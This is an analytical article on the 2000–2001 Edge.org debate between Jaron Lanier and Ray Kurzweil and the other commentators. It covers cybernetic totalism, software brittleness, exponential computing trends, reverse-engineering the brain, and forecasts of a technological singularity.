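# The Edge debate over Jaron Lanier's "One-Half of a Manifesto" and the singularity (2000–2001)

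## The exchange and Lanier's case against "cybernetic totalism"

In September 2000 the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier published an essay, *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), on Edge.org. In it he attacked a set of beliefs that he found common among his colleagues and named "cybernetic totalism". The last and most dramatic of these is that computers will soon overwhelm humanity and transform life on Earth. Thirteen scientists and writers commented on the essay, and Lanier answered them. In July 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts were one of the essay's main targets, replied at length.

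Lanier was an insider. Damien Cave's profile *Artificial Stupidity* credits him with coining the term "virtual reality" before he was 25. He founded VPL, the first business to try to put the idea into practice, according to Harvey Blume in The American Prospect. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet over the internet in a shared simulated room. He was also a working musician.

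Edge grew out of the Reality Club, a circle of intellectuals around the literary agent John Brockman that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and museums. Members presented their work on the understanding that the others would challenge it. Edge describes the club's debates as rigorous and "sometimes impolite". The club moved online in 1996, and the site ran members' comments with the essays it published.

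Edge dates the essay November 10, 2000 on its own page and November 11 in a list of that year's essays, but the text was circulating by late September. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, copied it to a mailing list on September 29, and Kurzweil dates a comment by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to September 25. By October 22 the humanities scholar Willard McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, was quoting replies by the historian George Dyson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lanier answered the comments in November. That month he also wrote *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which questioned Kurzweil's use of historical trends after the two had spoken back to back at an event in Atlanta. The manifesto appeared in the magazine Wired in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Kurzweil's rebuttal, *One Half of an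 Argument* (2001), is dated July 29, 2001.

Kurzweil, who worked on pattern recognition, had described what he expected from machine intelligence in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, looked forward to thinking machines, "mind children", that would cure poverty. Eric Drexler had become known for *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, took such forecasts seriously and feared them. Dixon (2000) reports in *Manifest Technology* that Joy warned, in an April 2000 cover story for Wired, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Lanier thought these hopes and fears rested on the same mistake about computers.

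The timetable behind them came from Moore's law, which Lanier states as a doubling of computing speed for a given cost every year and a half or so. Over thirty years, that would multiply speed about a million times, and he accepted that a cheap consumer machine might be that much faster than his own by about 2030. The futurists thought this growth would lead to the singularity, which Kurzweil defines for the debate as a time when nonbiological intelligence dominates purely biological intelligence. He expected it around 2040 or 2050. Lanier's essay uses the term "criticality" instead and puts it at about 2020. Kurzweil objected that 2020 was only his date for adequate hardware.

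### The six beliefs

The word "cybernetic" goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared the steering of a ship with the feedback in a mechanical device such as a thermostat. Lanier thought this one of the most powerful metaphors anyone had found. He reserved "totalism" for people who treat it as the only one, and gave what he called a partial roster of their beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
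2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will speed up improvement in the quality of information systems as well as in their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that life and matter become as changeable as software is supposed to be, and computers will soon overwhelm people.

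Lanier held that a person must accept the first five beliefs before reaching the sixth. If people are patterns of information, a machine can in principle have whatever they have. If experience counts for nothing, a machine without it lacks nothing. Nobody knows how to write a program that designs its own successors, so the software will have to develop by Darwinian evolution. Moore's law provides the speed, and therefore the predicted date.

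The beliefs Lanier lists are less closely linked than he suggests. Machines could overwhelm people whether or not anyone's experience matters, and Kurzweil, who refused the label of cybernetic totalist, agreed with Lanier in rejecting the third belief but kept his own forecast. That forecast depends mainly on the second, fourth and fifth beliefs.

Lanier was puzzled that some of the people who had stated the earlier beliefs most sharply, such as Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins, had said little about the sixth. He could not imagine either of them speculating about whether nanorobots might take over the planet, and he wondered whether they saw a flaw in the reasoning. The flaw he proposed was that the prophets had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break for reasons that people can't always trace. He asked readers to judge this objection separately from his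 "admittedly provocative" views on the other five points. This was sensible, because his views on mind and experience rest partly on taste and faith, as he says himself, while a claim about how real software behaves can be tested against evidence.

Blume, writing in The American Prospect, thought the manifesto's most distinctive feature was its hostility to totalism as such, and he complained that the respondents had passed over it to haggle about practical matters. Blume is partly right, since Lanier does attack totalism directly. He compares the new creed with Marxism, whose greatest crime, he writes, was less its many false claims than its claim to be the complete path to understanding life. He also accuses technologists of "campus imperialism", the habit of declaring that one's own discipline contains all the others. But this criticism doesn't show that the creed's forecasts are wrong.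 Lanier needed his argument about software to refute the sixth belief, so the respondents were right to debate it.

### Why faster machines need not mean better software

Lanier starts from the brittleness of software, its tendency to fail outright when something is slightly wrong instead of getting slightly worse. A program with one wrong character, for example, may not run at all. Cave reports that Lanier, with the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky as a mentor, spent much of his twenties trying to build software without this fault. He failed, and he came to see the ambition as one that every gifted young programmer has and outgrows.

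Brittleness leads to lock-in. When small changes to a piece of code can break everything that depends on it, people leave it alone and build on top of it until the early choices are too hard to undo. Lanier had hated the UNIX operating system in the 1970s and was appalled that, under the name Linux, it had become the great hope of 2000. As a program grows, it contains more of this inherited code and more small incompatibilities between parts written in different contexts. Planning ahead would help, but it is slow and expensive. Lanier argues that Moore's law causes some of the mess, because the steady arrival of faster chips pushes programmers to release new versions quickly.

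The next issue is overhead, the extra work that a program takes on as its data grows. For many procedures, this work grows faster than the data. If a program compares every file on a disk with every other file, doubling the number of files means about four times as many comparisons, and a machine 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as many files in the same time. Lanier says that surprisingly few of the most essential algorithms have overheads that grow only in proportion to their data. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the slowest can hold up the rest.

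He illustrates the point with two of his laptops. On the one he owned around 1990, an indexing program took about an hour to read through all his files so that he could later search them by content. His laptop in 2000 was far faster and had far more capacity, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

Ten years contain between six and seven doublings of eighteen months each, which makes the newer machine about 100 times as fast. If the job had stayed the same size, it would have taken 36 seconds instead of an hour. If "overnight" means ten hours, the program took 1,000 times as long as that, so the work had grown about a thousandfold. Some of this apparent growth was probably time spent waiting for data, since disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off the disks.

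Data can grow faster than chip speed, so a buyer of a faster chip may end up with a slower search. Lanier was right that people who extrapolated from chips alone tended to forget this. But it does not follow that the software had got worse or could not improve. The new laptop finished overnight a job that would have taken the old one 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a better indexing method might have shortened the run without any new hardware. Lanier concedes in passing that speech recognition and translation had improved, and that he is not being "entirely fair". His conclusion is also more careful than his jokes about superintelligent robots brought down by a Windows crash. He sees no evidence that Moore's law can outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves open the possibility that such achievements will come.

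Some of Lanier's colleagues thought it would be enough to find one layer of a system that can change quickly and let Moore's law work on it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, might run on top of Linux and grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system underneath. Lanier answered that in every known case, a layer that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to turn into owls. A programmer can quickly write a Java applet (a small program that runs inside a web page), but it will look much like all the other applets. The slow layers, such as operating systems, protect the fast ones and also limit what the whole system can become.

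If this were a law, it would rule out the runaway self-improvement on which the sixth belief depends. But Lanier claims only that it "might be an inherent trade-off", and his few examples from biology and web design don't support a stronger claim. He is similarly cautious on the wider question of whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because of its nature. He says no question matters more to the future of mankind if the futurists' scenarios have any credibility, but he offers only some "metaphorical support" for the second answer, from the slowness of natural evolution.

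### Artificial intelligence as a belief

Lanier called artificial intelligence a belief system rather than a technology, and said the industry kept selling it under new names, from "expert systems" in one generation of programmers to "intelligent agents" in the next. In an earlier essay, *Agents of Alienation*, he had attacked intelligent agents, programs meant to act on a user's behalf, as "both wrong and evil."

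Lanier's argument begins with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person conversing with it can tell it from a human. Lanier argued that a machine could pass either because it had risen to the human level or because the human had sunk, and that Turing had assumed only the first was possible. He expected a program to win the annual prize contest modelled on the test within some years. He thought the contest distracted people from the small Turing tests that computers were already passing every day, whenever someone put up with stupid software.

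Lanier's main example is credit ratings. He says Americans arrange their finances to suit the simple programs that score them, and even borrow money they do not need because the programs reward a record of borrowing. In his view, they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart, and they keep trusting it despite a wave of personal bankruptcies during a time of prosperity and low unemployment.

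This is a strained reading of Turing. Turing's judge is trying to catch the machine out, while the borrower knows that the scorer is a program and goes along with it because lenders rely on the result. The borrower's case shows that a crude program can have power over people without being intelligent. But Lanier is still right that when a person and a machine come to seem alike, an observer cannot tell from the likeness alone which of them has changed.

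Lanier also blames the belief for bad products. Microsoft Word tried to predict what its users meant to type, and almost everyone he asked hated the feature. He told Cave how irritating it was to type "tele-i", his abbreviation for tele-immersion, while Word kept capitalizing the "i". He said programmers were sacrificing the user to a fantasy that computers were turning into creatures. The annoyance was real, but Lanier is guessing at the programmers' motives. A company might add such a feature because it expects customers to like it.

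Lanier calls his main objection pragmatic. He argues that people who believe in AI accept worse software now, whatever may one day be possible. He also refuses to grant computers moral standing, leaving them outside what he calls the "circle of empathy", and ultimately attributes this refusal to faith.

An intelligent program might evolve even if people could not write one. Researchers had been trying this for over a decade by generating many variants of a program, keeping those that performed best and varying them again. Lanier took part in such work and enjoyed it. He said he was not a creationist and thought natural evolution was enough to have produced people, but he doubted whether the same process explains how people think and whether it would produce useful code.

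Lanier argues that natural selection is superb at refining an existing design but poor at strategy. Because it proceeds by small improvements, it can get stuck on a design that no small change would improve, even when a much better one exists. Evolution produced marvellous feet, fins and claws, he writes, but never a wheel, which people invented and which many creatures could have used. He suggests that rational thought may therefore do something that arose through a Darwinian process but that Darwin's theory does not explain. He allows that hands may simply have had different inventions within reach than DNA did, but says it is too early to be certain of that. His more direct evidence comes from programming, where ten years of evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software better in general. A decade is too short to show what the method could achieve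 in the long run, but in 2000 the believers were relying on a method that had not yet produced the results they expected.

Lanier saw a loss of nerve behind this hope. The first generations of AI researchers had assumed that minds build abstract representations of the world, and had tried for decades to give computers the same ability, including common sense. According to Lanier, the field then gave up without admitting it, and many practitioners he met wanted programs that did useful things and hardly cared how they worked. He also doubted that people could recognize a superior digital species if one appeared, and suggested that anyone who expected it to be obvious should visit a dog show and listen to what owners say about their pets.

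### Helpdesks, immortals and responsibility

Lanier's own forecasts assumed that hardware would keep improving while software stayed mediocre. He wrote that after another twenty or thirty years of Moore's law, maintaining the world's computers would occupy almost everyone alive, creating "a planet of helpdesks". He had argued elsewhere that this would be a good thing because it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. He already saw signs of it in biotechnology, where every laboratory and firm had its own isolated databases and models. He expected tired researchers to go on transferring data between them by hand.

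In his darker forecast, Lanier argued that information systems make markets more efficient, so people who are good at getting rich can do it in months instead of decades and have more of their lives left to get richer. Even if everyone gains, the gap widens as long as the rich gain faster than the poor. In 2000 the rich and the rest still had much the same bodies, but Lanier feared that biotechnology would let the ultra-rich buy better genes for their children and near-immortality for themselves, until by the middle of the century the two groups might hardly be recognizable as one species.

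In Lanier's scenario, the quality of software determines who gets to live. Altering a body safely means designing the change and checking it for side effects, and poor software makes that work so slow and costly that only the richest can afford it. Good software would make near-immortality cheap, but it would also make the engineered epidemics that Joy feared cheap, and Lanier did not think the planet had room for everyone to live forever. He calls it an irony of his position that the faults that drive computer users mad are also the best insurance the species has. The forecast requires software bad enough to keep the treatment expensive but good enough for it to work, which is a narrow range. When Cave told Lanier that his pessimism fit poorly with his faith in software's failures, he replied that he was following one scenario to its end, and that he was an optimist who thought people could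 avoid it.

At the end of the essay, Lanier agrees with his opponents that huge and sudden change is coming, but argues that responsibility for whatever happens will lie with "individual people who do specific things". He thinks treating technology as autonomous is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believe it stop taking charge. He then considers three versions of the story in which swarms of microscopic robots take over the world, and finds that humans remain in control in each. The robots may run old software, in which case, he says, there will at least be good video games. They may evolve as natural organisms do, and so do little for millions of years. Or they may do new things soon but depend on people.

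Lanier leaves out the case that worried Joy, in which robots soon do new things and do not need people. His only justification for leaving it out is his argument about software, so his prediction that humans will stay in control is only as strong as that argument. The moral claim that people who build and deploy a machine must answer for what it does does not depend on the software argument, and would hold even for a machine that its makers could no longer control.

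Lanier therefore told Cave that computing should have its own Hippocratic oath, so that programmers would put the user ahead of the advance of their field, as a physician puts the patient ahead of medical science.

Lanier called the essay "one half of a manifesto" because he did not want readers to take him for an enemy of computers. He was "more delighted than ever" to be working on them. A full manifesto, he wrote, would describe and promote the digital culture that was growing up around the world largely without the technological elite, and that implicitly rejected that elite's creed. The examples he gave Cave were the music-sharing service Napster, his own work on tele-immersion, and the open-source movement, although he could not stand Linux, one of its products.

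## Kurzweil's reply: exponential trends and copying the brain

Kurzweil showed graphs of exponential growth at the event in Atlanta where he and Lanier both spoke, and labelled them a "countdown" to the singularity. One graph extended Moore's law back to mechanical calculators. Another ran from the Cambrian explosion, an ancient burst of new animal forms, to modern technology. In his postscript, Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find. Lanier saw many separate bursts of exponential growth in history, each of which ran into some limit.

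### Four trends that stopped

Lanier's first example was space exploration. A pessimist could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that exploration was bound to wind down. Lanier didn't believe this forecast, but he thought Kurzweil's method was essentially the same. His second example was the dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in a kind of arms race. A dinosaur futurist, whom Lanier called the "Kurzweilosaurus", might have predicted descendants as big as the universe.

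The third was a forecast from 1966, which the online text of the postscript misdates to 1666. Lanier says Time magazine predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would work for a living and every citizen would receive a comfortable stipend. This slightly overstates the forecast. Time's *The Futurists* reported one estimate that 10% of the population would still be working, compared with 40% in 1966, and another that even nonworking families would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year. The forecast was still badly wrong, although technology and productivity had kept growing exponentially. Lanier suggested several reasons, including population growth, unequal wealth, the work ethic and the cost of a country built around cars and freeways.

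Lastly, Lanier recalled the social progress of the 1960s. Anyone could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements that followed as an exponential widening of the circle of empathy, the set of beings that people think deserve moral consideration. The curve pointed to a singularity in about 1969, when he was nine. He wrote that many of his elders became depressed when it didn't arrive.

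Kurzweil had a good answer to the dinosaur example. A larger body may or may not help an animal, since a smaller one may be more agile, but a buyer always gains when the same money buys more computation. The pressure to improve price-performance therefore never reverses. That pressure doesn't guarantee that engineers will find a way to improve it, so Kurzweil relied on history to argue that they would.

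### Five technologies in a row

According to Kurzweil, each computing technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off as engineers exhaust its potential. As the limit approaches, they have more reason to look for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep the vacuum inside them. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in a century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

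Kurzweil was accused of selecting his data points to fit the trend, and he replied that the trend became clearer as he added more of them. Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a companion essay from January of that year. He found that speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

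He also gave a reason for the pattern. Suppose computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and engineers add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Then *dW/dt = kW*, where *k* is a constant, and both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows, the exponential growth rate rises. The weak point is the assumption that a given amount of computing power always produces the same amount of useful knowledge. If each advance is harder to find than the last, growth slows.

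Two months after Kurzweil's reply, the economist William Nordhaus made a separate estimate in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). He found that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before World War II, whereas Kurzweil's doubling time implies about a thousandfold improvement between 1910 and 1940 alone. From 1940 to 2001, Nordhaus found average growth of 55% a year, or a doubling about every 19 months. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, his later version of the study, again found a major break in the trend around the war.

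Lanier's suspicion therefore has some basis for the early part of the curve, where the result depends heavily on the choice of machines and how they are measured. The growth after 1940 is not in doubt, and it continued after the debate. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

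Another difficulty is that a sum of S-curves may itself be an S-curve. Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil accepted that matter and energy limit computation, but he did not expect anyone to come near that limit before 2100. A singularity by 2050 does not require endless growth, so Modis's general rule is not enough to refute it without an estimate of where the limit lies.

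Kurzweil dealt less well with Lanier's other examples. He did not discuss space exploration. The closest he came was transportation, which he thought had stopped improving because telephones and networks now met many of the needs travel used to meet. That explanation does not extend to space missions, which a video call cannot replace, and in giving it he conceded that a technology can stall when people stop needing more of it. He also denied that lock-in was holding transportation back, arguing that the internet too had an enormous infrastructure and was still expanding. But a network can add millions of machines while keeping its early design choices, so its growth is poor evidence against lock-in.

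Kurzweil also did not answer the example of the 1960s. The example is a stronger objection to the graph that starts with the Cambrian explosion than to his computing graph, because anyone can check calculations per second per dollar, while "social progress" has no unit. In his reply, Kurzweil repeated the longer history, from body plans to *Homo sapiens* to the World Wide Web, without saying what single quantity he was measuring.

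Kurzweil said of Time's forecast only that one wrong prediction does not discredit all discussion of trends. This is true, but Lanier had chosen a case in which the trend continued and the expected result did not follow. Kurzweil's own forecast similarly depends on cheap computation leading to machine intelligence.

Kurzweil blamed Lanier's doubts on "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he took from a colleague. He thought engineers who struggle with a problem every day underestimate how fast their field is moving. In 1985, for example, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many scoffed at a plan to finish the genome in fifteen years. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in about fourteen years. The example is a good one, but the biochemists knew how many letters they had to read, while nobody had a comparable measure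 of the distance to human-level intelligence.

### Software on Kurzweil's own figures

Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware would not be enough, but thought Lanier had exaggerated the failures of software. Programs that landed aircraft or monitored patients in critical care were complex and very rarely broke down. This refutes the idea that complex software must be unreliable. Lanier's complaint, however, was that programmers could not make it both reliable and easy to modify. On the slower response of computers to a keypress, Kurzweil said that users kept demanding more functions, and he invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a fifteen-year-old machine.

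His best example of progress was speech recognition:

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time needed to train it | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

A dollar bought 10,000 times as many words of vocabulary in 2001 as in 1985. Some of this gain probably came from faster computers and a larger market, so it does not measure progress in programming alone.

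Kurzweil estimated from forty years of experience that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He said three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year in the mid-1970s.

Twenty-nine yearly doublings between 2001 and 2030 would improve hardware about 500 million-fold, and Nordhaus's slower average rate would improve it about 330,000-fold. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would rise only about 30-fold over the same period. If a program with human-level intelligence would have taken a million person-years to write in 2001, it would still take more than 30,000 in 2030.

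Kurzweil was defending software, but his figures support Lanier's claim that it lags far behind hardware. They also mean that programmers could not be expected to write human-level intelligence line by line in the time he allowed. Lanier had accused the believers of relying on Darwinian evolution as a "Deus ex Machina" to fill this gap. Kurzweil proposed copying the brain instead of running a huge evolutionary program, which he agreed would get stuck, or entering human knowledge by hand, as the builders of the expert system CYC were trying to do.

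### Copying the brain region by region

Kurzweil's plan for reverse-engineering the brain starts with finding out how its parts connect. He says it is already possible in principle to freeze a dead brain and scan it one very thin layer at a time. Scanners outside the skull were also improving. He expected that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from close up.

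Researchers would then work out what each region does with the signals it receives and write software that does the same. Kurzweil stressed that the brain has hundreds of regions, with different kinds of neurons and different patterns of connection, and is not one large neural network. The software need not imitate every neuron, because a simpler procedure can sometimes produce the same output from the same input. Moravec and others thought this could cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1,000. Electronic circuits were already some ten million times faster than connections between neurons, so a machine that had learned the brain's methods could outperform it.

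Kurzweil's main evidence that this could work came from Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. In Watts's model, the cochlea in the inner ear turns vibration into a changing pattern of frequencies, which passes along five parallel pathways. One group of cells detects sudden sounds, for example, and another region compares when a sound reaches each ear, which helps to locate it. Kurzweil reported that the software matched human performance in subtle hearing tests. A speech recognizer that received sound processed by Watts's model could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do.

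This was real evidence, but it came from a part of the brain that is unusually easy to model. Researchers can measure the sound that enters the ear and compare the model's output with what people hear. They have no such clear test for a region involved in planning or understanding a sentence. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, described the cochlea and the auditory brainstem as well understood by 2003, but said that researchers were still working out the regions of the cortex used to understand speech and separate mixed sounds. Kurzweil nevertheless called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

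The second part of his answer was self-organizing software. Kurzweil's field, pattern recognition, used neural networks, evolutionary programs and Markov models, which represent data such as speech as a sequence of states, with a probability of passing from each state to the next. The programmer writes a learning procedure, and the system forms its detailed behaviour from examples. It can therefore become more complex without a matching growth in handwritten code or the brittleness of such code. This addresses the gap in his figures, because thirtyfold productivity matters less if people no longer have to write most of the system.

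Kurzweil also mentioned a route that did not depend on copying the brain in detail. People could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then have them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the second decade of the century. But he called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" and gave this one a single paragraph.

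### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design was simple enough to copy. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of this is repetition, and one sequence, ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He estimated that 23 million bytes of useful information remained, less than in Microsoft Word. The brain that develops from the genome has about 100 trillion connections, and he thought a list of them would hold a million times as much information as the genome.

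A small genome can produce such a brain because it contains rules for growth instead of a list of connections. One rule can produce the same wiring pattern many times. Chance adds variation, and experience then adjusts the connections to fit the world.

Later neuroscience supports this part of the argument. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) writes that the wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to specify explicitly, and calls the compression a "genomic bottleneck". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more, in line with Kurzweil's figure of a million. The compressed rules can also encode a great deal of skill. For example, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a spider can build a web soon after birth.

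Kurzweil's byte count was much less secure. He estimated the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes in January 2001 and at 12 million in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). But even the full 800 million bytes would be tiny compared with a list of the connections, so his argument does not depend on an exact figure.

The biologist PZ Myers (2010) made a more serious objection in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that the size of a seed does not limit how complex the thing that grows from it can become, because later interactions keep adding information. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor does not show that all the software running on it must be simple. The genome works only inside a living cell and a developing body, which Kurzweil's count leaves out.

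Myers's comparison is weaker when applied to what a person learns. Kurzweil himself had said that experience makes the brain far more complex. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) cites an estimate that people store only one or two bits a second in permanent memory, or a couple of gigabits in a long life. If that is right, experience also supplies far less information than a list of the brain's connections would contain.

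Kurzweil's argument also doesn't support a predicted date, because it doesn't show how long it would take to find the rules. A short program can be extremely hard to discover, and evolution needed billions of years to arrive at this one. Researchers cannot work it out from the genome alone, since they would have to know how each gene affects the growing brain. Kurzweil later told Myers that he had never proposed reverse-engineering the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to show that a comparable system would not need trillions of lines of code. The argument is a good one for that limited claim.

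### The dates and the double-edged sword

Kurzweil predicted that by 2020, $1,000 would buy enough computation to emulate a human brain. He expected the software to follow in about 2030, and the singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050.

For the hardware, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. If the price-performance of hardware doubles every year, then even if this estimate is 1,000 times too low, the hardware would arrive only ten years later. The software date had no such margin for error, because his "conservative" schedule for modeling the brain, thirty years from 2001, ended in 2031. That left no time to build a working intelligence from the models by 2030.

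Kurzweil called this future neither utopian nor dystopian, whereas Lanier had described it as a coming doom. He thought technology amplifies both the creative and the destructive sides of human nature. Machine intelligence and nanotechnology might end poverty and clean up pollution, but they would also bring "profound new problems and dangers". On balance he was hopeful, and he described evolution as moving in a spiritual direction, towards greater intelligence, beauty and love.

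Kurzweil also thought Lanier was wrong to fear that only the rich would benefit, because falling prices would soon make these technologies almost free, as they had with information on the web. His argument depends on medicine becoming cheaper the way computing does, which bad software prevents in Lanier's scenario.

Kurzweil wrote that the story of the twenty-first century was still open, but he meant only how people would use their technology. He expected its exponential progress to continue in any case. He thought Lanier would agree that "our destiny is in our hands", but added that he counted technology as part of those hands. Lanier, however, had insisted that the responsibility belongs to individual people.

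## Dennett, Brooks, the Dysons and others on minds, evolution and bad code

The people who commented on Lanier's essay did not divide into supporters of Lanier and supporters of Kurzweil. George Dyson agreed with Lanier that software was bad, and thought that bad software would help bring machines to life. Dennett, whom Lanier had called a cybernetic totalist, reportedly thought it foolish to hope for physical immortality. Brooks attacked Lanier's view of the mind, but Kurzweil's view of it was closer to Lanier's than to Dennett's.

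Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists nine contributors besides these three and the physicist Freeman Dyson, George's father: Philip Anderson, John Baez, Cliff Barney, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Lee Smolin, Bruce Sterling, Henry Warwick and Margaret Wertheim. Lanier had criticized Kelly in the essay, writing that Kelly and another author, Robert Wright, saw reality as a big computer program running "the Darwin algorithm".

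### George Dyson's praise of sloppy code

Dyson took his argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked at a time when programmers could correct their code but could not trust the hardware from one moment to the next. Von Neumann's last paper on the theory of computing, published in 1956, dealt with building reliable systems from unreliable parts. The basic remedy is to have several copies of a part do the same calculation and accept the majority's answer. If there are three copies and each fails independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.03% for parts that fail 1% of the time. The part that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann's full scheme repeated the voting too.

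In the passage that McCarty copied to his mailing list, Dyson says that bad hardware and bad code produce the same results. He praises "sloppy instructions" and thinks perfect code would have left people stuck in a "programmed, deterministic universe devoid of life". He describes crashing Windows, ambiguous shared files and "living fossil operating systems" as a primordial soup that is pushing computing towards what he calls template-based addressing, the method by which molecules find each other in a cell.

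Dyson is wrong that the results are the same. Von Neumann's method works because worn or noisy parts tend to fail at different times. Three copies of a program with the same mistake will all give the same wrong answer, so a vote won't catch it. Separately written versions help only where their programmers make different mistakes.

His point about addressing is better. An ordinary computer fetches data from a numbered location, and if the number is wrong, it fetches the wrong data. A molecule in a cell binds to its partner by shape, wherever the partner is, and a slightly imperfect fit is often good enough. Software that located data by resemblance would avoid much of the brittleness Lanier complained of.

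But bad code only gives people a reason to want software that tolerates errors. In nature, organisms that tolerate errors leave more descendants, so tolerance spreads without anyone planning it. With software, people decide which programs to copy, and they may put up with many faults, as they did when Windows spread to most of the world's desktop computers while it was still crashing.

Even if a digital world did come to life, it might not become intelligent. Lanier reports that the computer scientist Danny Hillis saw evolution as increasing some hard-to-define quality that people have more of than single cells do. Lanier leaned towards the view of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that if evolution has any direction, it is towards greater variety. If Gould was right, faulty programs might evolve into endless new kinds of digital germ without ever producing anything that could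 think.

In 2006 Lanier was still contrasting brittle code with forgiving biology, writing of a "smoothness" in the way living things respond to changes in their genetic information. The open-source programmer Eric Raymond called this a "factual howler" in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). His counterexample was the fruit fly's homeobox genes, which lay out the body and in which one small mutation can do drastic damage. He added that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes that can fail. Raymond shows that biology is not smooth everywhere, but not that it is as brittle as software. Many mutations have no visible effect, while a random change to a program's text will often stop it from running.

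According to McCarty, Freeman Dyson compared his son George's response with the end of his own book *Origins of Life*. The book proposes that life began as a chemistry that could survive many errors, and that exact copying came later. Dyson evidently saw a resemblance between the two ideas, but he did not necessarily share George's hopes for software. His view of minds fitted neither Lanier's position nor Kurzweil's. In a talk that Edge published in May 2000, he suggested that atoms, humans and God may have "minds that differ in degree but not in kind."

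Lanier ended his answer to the commentators by claiming that fundamental intellectual achievement is not inexorably speeding up. In his postscript, he explains that he sees science as advancing in bursts. Physics had one around 1900 and physicists were still searching for the next, while biology was in the middle of one in 2000. This fits his view that better software would take new ideas as well as faster chips. Since a burst may begin at any time, nobody can rule out an early breakthrough.

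### Dennett's dilemma

Dennett asked whether Lanier was complaining that the totalists' dream is impossible for deep reasons, or that the totalists are cheerleaders whom people must not follow because they could succeed. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since there is little reason to fear the success of a project that cannot work. Lanier's argument about software supports the first, but he sounds as alarmed as Joy, who had made the second.

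Dennett thought the best reading combined the two: the totalists are wrong, but if people take them seriously they will end up creating something else that is evil. This is a fair account of much of the essay. In Lanier's example of credit ratings, no machine has become intelligent, yet borrowers rearrange their lives to suit one. The harm comes from the belief, so it can happen even if every forecast fails. The reading no longer holds if the forecasts come true, because people would then have to deal with the machines the totalists had promised, and Joy's complaint would be the one that mattered.

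Dennett had noticed a similar tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and became a critic of his own field. Dennett thought his criticisms "important" and "reasoned", but said they won him a crowd of fashionable admirers who understood almost nothing about the technology and only welcomed an ally "against the Godless Machines". He warned Lanier that such people would love his message too, "but they are not your friends", and suggested that Lanier's criticisms deserved readers who would try to understand them.

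A blunter line from the same reply appears in a later mailing-list post by Du Pasquier (2002), *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." The warning about admirers is good advice to a writer, but foolish supporters don't make an argument worse.

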